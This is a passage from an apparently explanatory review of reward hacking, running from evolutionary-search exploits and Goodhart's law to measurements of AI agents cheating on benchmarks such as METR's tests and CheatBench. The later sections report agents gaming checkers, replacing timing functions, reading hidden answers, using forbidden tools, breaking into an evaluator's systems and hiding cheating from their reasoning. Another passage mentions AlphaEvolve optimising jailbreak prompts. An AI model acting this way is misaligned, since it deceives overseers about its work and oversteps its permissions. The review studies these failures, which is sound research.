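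Evolution seems most useful when a good program can be improved many times, as on the Heilbronn problem, and least useful when the model's attempts from scratch already come close to the best score. Designers can find out which is true of their own task by comparing evolution with repeated sampling on it. FunSearch's cap set and AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm may be examples of the first case, but they are records from large searches, and a record alone does not show that sampling would have failed.

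### New ideas and recalled ones

A language model's training data may have included the solution, or most of it, whereas a genetic algorithm that starts with random strings has no earlier solutions to draw on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is a clear sign of a true discovery. This is convincing for the result itself, since a model cannot copy a 512-point cap set that nobody has published, but less convincing for the ideas behind the result, which may be old.

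Apart from trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set in four dimensions was identical to a published construction outside one three-dimensional part of the space and similar to it inside that part. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper. The language model could still have encountered the paper in training, or it could have reached the same construction from more general knowledge, and the finished program would look the same either way.

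An experiment with Nikodym sets in two dimensions raises the same problem. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could not match the best known sets. The researchers then gave it one hint, the size that was possible, and it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the best known size in several ways. The hint may have led the model to draw on published work, or it may have led the search to abandon approaches that could never reach that size.

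Smith takes the stronger view that language-model agents cannot reason beyond what they learned in training, and that automated research consists of "sampling, selection, and remixing". His experiment shows that the loop added little to the model's first attempts, but it does not show where the ideas in those attempts came from, or that a recombination of old ideas cannot be new. Georgiev and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve mainly with finding the right combination of standard ideas. This resembles Holland's account of building blocks, except that people discovered most of the blocks and the model learned them from what people wrote.

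Researchers can narrow down where a solution came from. If fresh samples from the same model already contain the main idea, the evolutionary search did not create it. A model also cannot have recalled an answer that was first published after its training data ends. Pelleriti and colleagues also retune the numbers in a program from the middle of a run, to see how much of the later gain they can get without changing the program's structure.

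Learning from human code may also make a search less likely to find something as alien as Thompson's circuit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that FunSearch tended to produce symmetric solutions and code that resembled what people write. This tendency does make the results easier to understand. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker model sometimes improved a search, possibly because its different suggestions increased variety.

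### Exploits of the evaluator

A search can exploit a faulty evaluator even when its edits are informed. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it only at a limited number of points, so a candidate can pass the check and still be negative between those points. When an evaluator relied on a cheap language model, AlphaEvolve also exploited the model's unreliable answers.

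The most extreme score in the comparisons by Oved and colleagues also came from an exploit. The task was to schedule 300 transactions, and the score rose as the total running time fell. The evaluator checked that a schedule contained no duplicates, but not that it included every transaction. One program scheduled only three transactions and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386.

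Selection spread this exploit as readily as it would have spread a real improvement. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Only three of 120 runs ended with a program that used the exploit, so a researcher who did one or two runs would probably have missed the fault. If the researcher had done 40 runs and kept the program with the highest score, they would have reported the exploit as a breakthrough.

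Google researchers had similar trouble when they used AlphaEvolve for safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their attempt to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between a standard probe and the best performance the team thought possible. In two designs that the team examined, AlphaEvolve had independently found something close to the researchers' own solution, which relies on the strongest signals in a text instead of an average over all of it.

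Some of the apparent progress was noise. A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so a search that keeps the highest scores tends to favor lucky runs. If 2,500 equally good designs had normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest-scoring one would appear about three and a half standard deviations better than it was. The team reduced the problem by training each design several times.

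Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so a crash raised the score. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem. Such surprises were common enough that they recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the search is not optimizing, and fixing the evaluator before starting a larger run.

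## How search exploits a faulty measure

Selection depends only on the score, so it favors a candidate that exploits a missing check as much as a good solution with the same score. The same process therefore produces both inventions and exploits, such as the program that scheduled only three of 300 transactions.

Exploiting a loophole in a measure is also often simpler than achieving what the measure was meant to capture, as Lehman and colleagues observe. For example, few programs correctly sort every possible list, but many broken programs return nothing. If the evaluator accepts an empty answer, a search will probably find one of the broken programs first.

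### A worked example

Suppose that most candidates do the job as intended, and their scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate in 10,000 instead triggers a fault in the evaluator and scores 6, although its true value is 0, the average for the others. The search draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one triggers the fault is 1 − 0.9999<sup>n</sup>.

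| Candidates | Chance of finding the fault | Average best honest score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 4.4 | about 0 |

As the search grows from 100 candidates to 10,000 and then 100,000, the winner's average recorded score rises from 2.5 to 5.2 and then 6.0, but its true value rises at first and then collapses. Only about one in a billion candidates that do not exploit the flaw scores above 6, so they have almost no chance of outscoring those that do. A researcher who tested the evaluator with 100 candidates would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

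The result depends on the score the fault produces. If that score were 3 instead of 6, about one honest candidate in 740 would beat it, and a search of 10,000 would usually contain more than a dozen. An exploit tends to win when it is more common than honest candidates that score at least as high. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers the fault, the two are equally common when the fault's score is about 3.7.

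The shape of the distribution matters for the same reason. If honest scores followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has a longer tail than the normal distribution, about one honest candidate in 400 would score above 6 and the exploit would rarely win. The normal distribution has some empirical support for language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that optimizing a language model against learned human preferences behaves much like picking the best of a series of normal draws.

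Real searches also do not draw candidates independently. A search that makes small changes to candidates without an exploit may never find one that requires a very different candidate. But if scores rise along the way, selection will lead the search to the exploit much sooner than chance would. Once one candidate has the exploit, it spreads quickly. In a program that keeps the better half of 100 candidates and copies each survivor once, an exploit that starts in one candidate fills the population in seven generations if nothing disrupts it.

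Finally, the exploit may not be worth 0. The designer loses less if it still does part of the job, but if it does damage, a long search can leave the designer worse off than picking a candidate at random.

### Poor measures

Karl Sims's falling towers got their speed from the potential energy of a tall body. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer. Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its speed, which removed that energy. Lehman and colleagues don't report the exploit returning.

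Peter Krcah had less success when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally also produced tall, motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored each creature by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, so a motionless tower got no credit.

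Krcah's repair closed one loophole but opened another, which let some creatures score almost ten times better. These creatures were extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, evolves changes to a program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the measure limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

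People had written these tests for human programmers, who would be unlikely to submit a sorting program that discards the data. Checking that the output contained the same items as the input would have ruled out the empty list. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the measure or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led the search to produce properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases.

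### Faults in the evaluator

Robert Feldt expected his search for aircraft-braking software to take many generations, so nearly perfect scores at the start made him suspicious. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found an overflow that recorded enormous forces as zero. The account in the anecdote collection does not cover how Feldt repaired the calculation or whether the search then found another fault.

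A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play the Atari game Q*bert and found two bugs in it. In one, which was already known, the player jumps off the platform to lure an enemy into following. The game awards points for the enemy's death but does not count the player's, so the player can repeat the trick until the time limit of 100,000 frames.

The other bug, previously unknown, appears when the player completes the first level in a particular sequence. The game does not move on to the next level, the platforms blink, and the player collects points by wandering about. Exploiting the bug raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug, even though people had been playing Q*bert for decades.

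Lehman and colleagues do not mention any repair to the game. Researchers use Atari games as a standard test, and scores on a corrected game could not be compared with earlier ones. The networks achieved high scores under the game's actual rules, so this counts as a failure only because researchers wanted the score to measure skill at the game as it was meant to be played.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and with the files missing, the evaluator gave perfect scores to it and other candidates. The researchers dealt with this and the other GenProg exploits by changing the measure or restricting what programs could do.

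Feldt's programs gave the simulator numbers it could not handle, but the GenProg candidate changed the evaluation itself. Researchers call this reward tampering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a special case of reward hacking. Tampering can also halt a search by giving every candidate a perfect score, which leaves no basis for selecting among them.

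Some evaluators need several repairs at once. Nick Cheney's simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground in one large step before the program detected a collision, and the force that pushed the cells back out drove the robots along. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

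### Regularities in the test

A test can also contain a pattern that reveals the answer. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that a network could not inherit the answer. The search still produced high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input.

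The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could be right every time by eating every other object, without identifying any of them. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with a high rate of mutation, and he wanted to prevent mutations that made them replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The test was faulty, and he needed more than one attempt to repair it.

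Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate at all, so the system let them survive. Any mutation that slowed replication only in response to those inputs gave an organism an advantage, so the organisms didn't need to understand that they were in a test.

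Ofria then supplied random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then perform the task and replicate faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

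Sims's repair lasted because it removed the energy the towers had used, and randomizing the food order removed the pattern the networks had relied on. Krcah replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another. When Ofria randomized the inputs, he still judged each organism by a short test, while his final repair tracked what the organisms did over time. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a repair is more likely to last if it removes the unearned advantage instead of just excluding the behaviour that revealed it.

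### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this observation to AI. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

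The slogan does not explain why a measure fails. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for one also selects for the difference between them. A basketball team that picks players only by height will get some tall players who are not very good.
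- Extremal: the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Feldt's simulator failed only when the forces became enormous.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not bring about the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the measure. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that reject their best applicants in order to look more selective.

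The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a candidate's measured score is its true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with an average of 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

expected true value = measured score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value and noise both have a variance of 1, half of any measured gain is real. The best of 100 candidates will measure about 3.5 on average and be worth about 1.8. The best of 10,000 will measure about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. Noise of this kind makes search less effective, but searching more candidates still produces a better winner on average.

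More search became harmful in the worked example because a few candidates had very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Long tails make the law more likely to apply, so knowing the typical size of an evaluator's errors is not enough to predict how well it will work in a long search.

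### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A true reward and a proxy, the reward that the designer actually uses, form a hackable pair if the agent has two possible policies, π and π′, such that:

J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′)

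In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the stated reward and lowers the true one.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the robot may neglect the kitchen. The pair is still unhackable, because the two rewards never rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

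The proxy that omits only the kitchen stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward but nothing under the proxy, so the proxy favours the worse robot.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When all policies are possible, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as high as possible are considered. When the agent has a finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward, beyond the trivial case in which every policy earns the same.

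The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever go from one to the other. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem shows that the reward alone can rarely guarantee safety, but it doesn't estimate how often hacking occurs.

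*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy too restrictive and proposes a different definition of reward hacking. The new definition applies only to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one the agent started with. Hacking occurs if optimizing that proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict and proves that its method of correcting a reward rules out hacking in this sense.

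The new threshold is closer to what most designers worry about, but it leaves out some failures. If the reference policy in the worked example picks a candidate at random, its average value is about 0. The exploit is also worth 0, so it would not count as hacking, even though a shorter search would have found something worth 2.9.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how true performance changes as optimization becomes stronger. They trained agents with nine faulty, or proxy, rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks, and recorded both the proxy and the true reward.

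The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of these, it dropped suddenly when the agent reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also made the average journey longer.

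Pan and colleagues deliberately made these rewards faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. A faulty reward did not always cause harm. In Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally earned more game points too. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued.

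Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores as the reward when training language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the team used a large reward model instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked them with the large one.

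One way to optimize was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. The team measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the large model's score followed these formulas, in which α and β are constants fitted to the data:

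best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

For best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the scores for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimization. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

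Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, because independent normal noise alone would not cause a fall. They did not expect the adversarial mechanism to appear, since their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

The two studies report different effects of agent size, but they do not contradict each other because their experiments differed. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that both over-optimized by similar amounts and that their true scores peaked at almost the same distance. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and found that larger networks often did more harm. Their agents could also discover entirely new behaviour, such as blocking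 a ramp.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the main result to methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching page on training with human feedback, describes the same pattern recurring in practice, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

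Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the greatest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning is similar to that in the worked example. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they cannot support a better choice than the best of 2M draws, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

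They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, again using a large reward model in place of people. Over that range, the square root of log M rises by only about 40%. That quantity explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain for noiseless comparisons and about 95% for noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, however, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

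Aouad and colleagues used the large model's scores to find these peaks, so the peaks show what perfect timing could achieve. A developer who has only the proxy cannot see when the true score starts to fall. In both studies, the large reward model is also an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the choices people make when comparing answers may themselves differ from what they want.

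### Are these ordinary bugs?

A sceptic could fairly describe many of these cases as ordinary programming errors, such as an overflow, a missing check or a badly written test, that programmers should simply fix. Most of the repairs that Lehman and colleagues report worked. Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolutionary search to test software, and his papers became important early work in what is now called search-based software engineering.

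A bug that affects one input in 10,000 may cause little trouble in normal use, but a search that selects for the bug's effect makes that rare input the usual result. For example, people had played Q*bert for decades before an evolutionary search found a bug the developers had not heard of and used it to set a record.

Some of the exploits involved no bug. Sims's simulator calculated the falls correctly, and the tests for the sorting program ran as written. Debugging compares a program with its specification, so it cannot find a fault in the specification. Someone has to look at the result and recognize that it is not what they wanted.

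Correcting a faulty measure can also fail, because the search may find another fault. When William Punch's search placed all its carbon atoms at a single point, the physicists working with him changed their model to rule this out. The search then found another low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model had been well tested only on arrangements that physicists would normally consider.

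In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree with sceptics that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. But they argue that this will not remain true for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes, because ruling out every harmful way to score well would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for that objective, which is far more than the evolutionary searches described here could do.

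## Unintended strategies in present AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code, read files and search the web. Agents exploit faulty measures as evolutionary searches do, but they can either learn an exploit in training or find one by searching within a single task.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make behaviour that scored well more likely. If an exploit scored well, the model will tend to exploit similar tasks later. The weights stay fixed during a task, but the agent may still find a shortcut that training never rewarded as it tries something, reads the error message, looks through the files and tries something else.

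Search within tasks can supply variation that training then selects from, much as mutation and selection work together in a genetic algorithm. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." A model found this idea while searching for a way to complete its task, and training would reinforce the idea if it raised the score.

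Researchers cannot tell from an exploit alone whether training or search within the task produced it. They can study training by comparing a model at different stages of training, or by comparing models trained with and without a chance to hack. They can study search within a task by keeping the model fixed and changing its instructions, its tools or the files it can see. Most published cheating rates are for finished models on fixed tasks, so they mix the effects of training and search.

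### How agents differ from blind evolution

Unlike the organisms that stopped replicating in Charles Ofria's test environment, a language-model agent has a description of its task in its prompt, and it can often restate the task correctly while working against it.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that would bind to a target, so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checker rejected its designs seven times, the agent searched the computer for a colleague's submission. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, but it opened the file in its next action.

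The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI uses "cheating" for any shortcut that breaks the rules of a task or falls outside its scope. The term does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

An agent that can describe its task can also search for exploits more effectively. A blind search finds an exploit only if random variation produces it, usually through changes that each raise the score. An agent can take several steps that don't raise the score as part of a plan. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked online for the answer key and tried to decode it. Rogero reports that two attempts succeeded and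 16 failed.

It is harder to establish why an agent takes a shortcut. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes in a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, the agent gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Written reasoning can show that an agent had the relevant information, but it is not a complete record of what caused the behaviour.

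### What training reinforces

Training can produce an unwanted habit without any search for a shortcut. In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. It had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but the model also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training made such answers more common, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of them, which strengthened the habit.

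Unintended strategies don't require reinforcement learning either. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained a program on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Like the networks that ate every other object, it had found a pattern in the data that predicted the answers.

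OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, provide more direct evidence about reinforcement learning because they compared different stages of the same model's training. They told OpenAI's o3 model what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it where the instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training progressed.

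### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Reinforcing exploits may also change unrelated behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to hack its coding tasks during reinforcement learning. When successful hacks passed 2% of attempts in a training step, the model began to misbehave more on all six tests of its wider behaviour. According to Rogero, this misbehaviour included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

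The team also trained a model on the same tasks with a penalty for hacking, and its misbehaviour scores did not rise, so practice at coding cannot explain the change. The penalty also worked as a remedy, but developers can penalize only the hacks they detect.

Another remedy, training on human preferences, removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations could have missed it. Inoculation prompting was more successful. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is not disobeying its instructions. Rogero notes that the reason it works is poorly understood, that later research found gaps in it, and that the Anthropic team recommends it only as one defence among several.

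The main limit of the set-up is that the researchers helped the model to hack by first training it on artificial documents to make it better at finding exploits. They report that these documents did not make it misbehave before it started hacking, and that misbehaviour also spread when they used a prompt instead. This answers the worry that the documents caused the result. The study shows what can happen once a model hacks regularly, but it does not measure how often ordinary training leads to that point.

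*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports a narrower effect from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Models trained on fairly harmless hacks went on to use hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The write-up describes this as "some evidence" that reinforcing one kind of hack can encourage others, but notes that the models may have behaved differently because they recognized a test.

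### METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models were exploiting the code that scored them. In its tests of AI research skills, models such as o3 replaced the function that measured time, which made their scores invalid.

METR also tried adding requests to the prompt on one task. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with reward hacking |
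|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An appeal to avoid shortcuts because the work would help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. With samples that small, even the difference between 80% and 95% could easily be chance. The table is good evidence that these requests did not solve the problem, but it doesn't reliably show whether any of them made it better or worse.

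By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to disrupt METR's main measurement, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that these tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

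METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work with exploits meant to reveal the hidden tests.

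| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules fully solves the problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same skill as working it out. Leaving cheating attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

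METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals. It was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly, which suggested that OpenAI would detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

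### CheatBench

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, is designed to measure cheating, which METR came across while trying to measure something else. Phan and colleagues gave agents assignments in ten categories, including mathematical research, protein design, chess and software repair. Each assignment makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue that leads to an answer. An agent counts as cheating if it follows the clue and reads the answer, even if it later admits this or never uses what it read, but not if it only finds the clue.

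The overall score is the average of the ten categories. Nine measure the share of attempts or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth measures sycophancy by how far an agent shifts a probability estimate towards the user's views or interests, so the overall score is not strictly a rate of cheating.

Scores for the nine agents in the main comparison ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These scores are averages, and some agents' results varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research but never in five of the other categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task, such as preparing documents for a client, but in only 2% of board games.

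Unlike METR in 2025, Phan and colleagues found that a short reminder could make a large difference. They added either "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" or "Don't cheat!" to the prompts.

| Agent | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" | With "own work" reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
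| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |

The reminders leave the weights unchanged, so they affect only the search within a task. The fall in GPT-6 Astra's score therefore means that it did not have a fixed disposition to cheat under the original prompt. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that developers had made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". This description fits GPT-6 Astra much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored higher with one of the reminders.

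The benchmark's design probably raises the rates. Phan and colleagues wanted success to appear possible, but in several categories an honest agent cannot succeed. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces and accepts an unrelated eight-digit number. In a drawing competition, every valid entry stays in sixth place regardless of quality.

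An honest agent in these tasks fails repeatedly and cannot tell that the checker is at fault. It is useful to measure how agents behave in that position because real tasks are sometimes impossible too. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. But cheating rates on impossible tasks do not show how often agents cheat when honest work can succeed.

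Small changes to a task can also greatly change how often agents break its rules. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, which asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, something no agent could do unaided. GPT-6 Astra consulted a forbidden chess engine in 90% of games. When the prompt instead asked it to show its chess ability "with other players", the rate fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games.

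The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its rate. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own software to a general-purpose alternative, its average rate across nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. A rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and set of tools rather than the model alone.

Agents that said they suspected a test of honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. The data therefore do not support the explanation that agents cheat because they fail to recognize such a test. Suspicion probably did not cause the difference, because an agent may be more likely to mention a test after it has found the planted clue.

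### Why published rates disagree

The security company Gray Swan also publishes rates, in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives figures for reward hacking across 25 test scenarios. The lowest is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three agents appear in both sets of results:

| Agent | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
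| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

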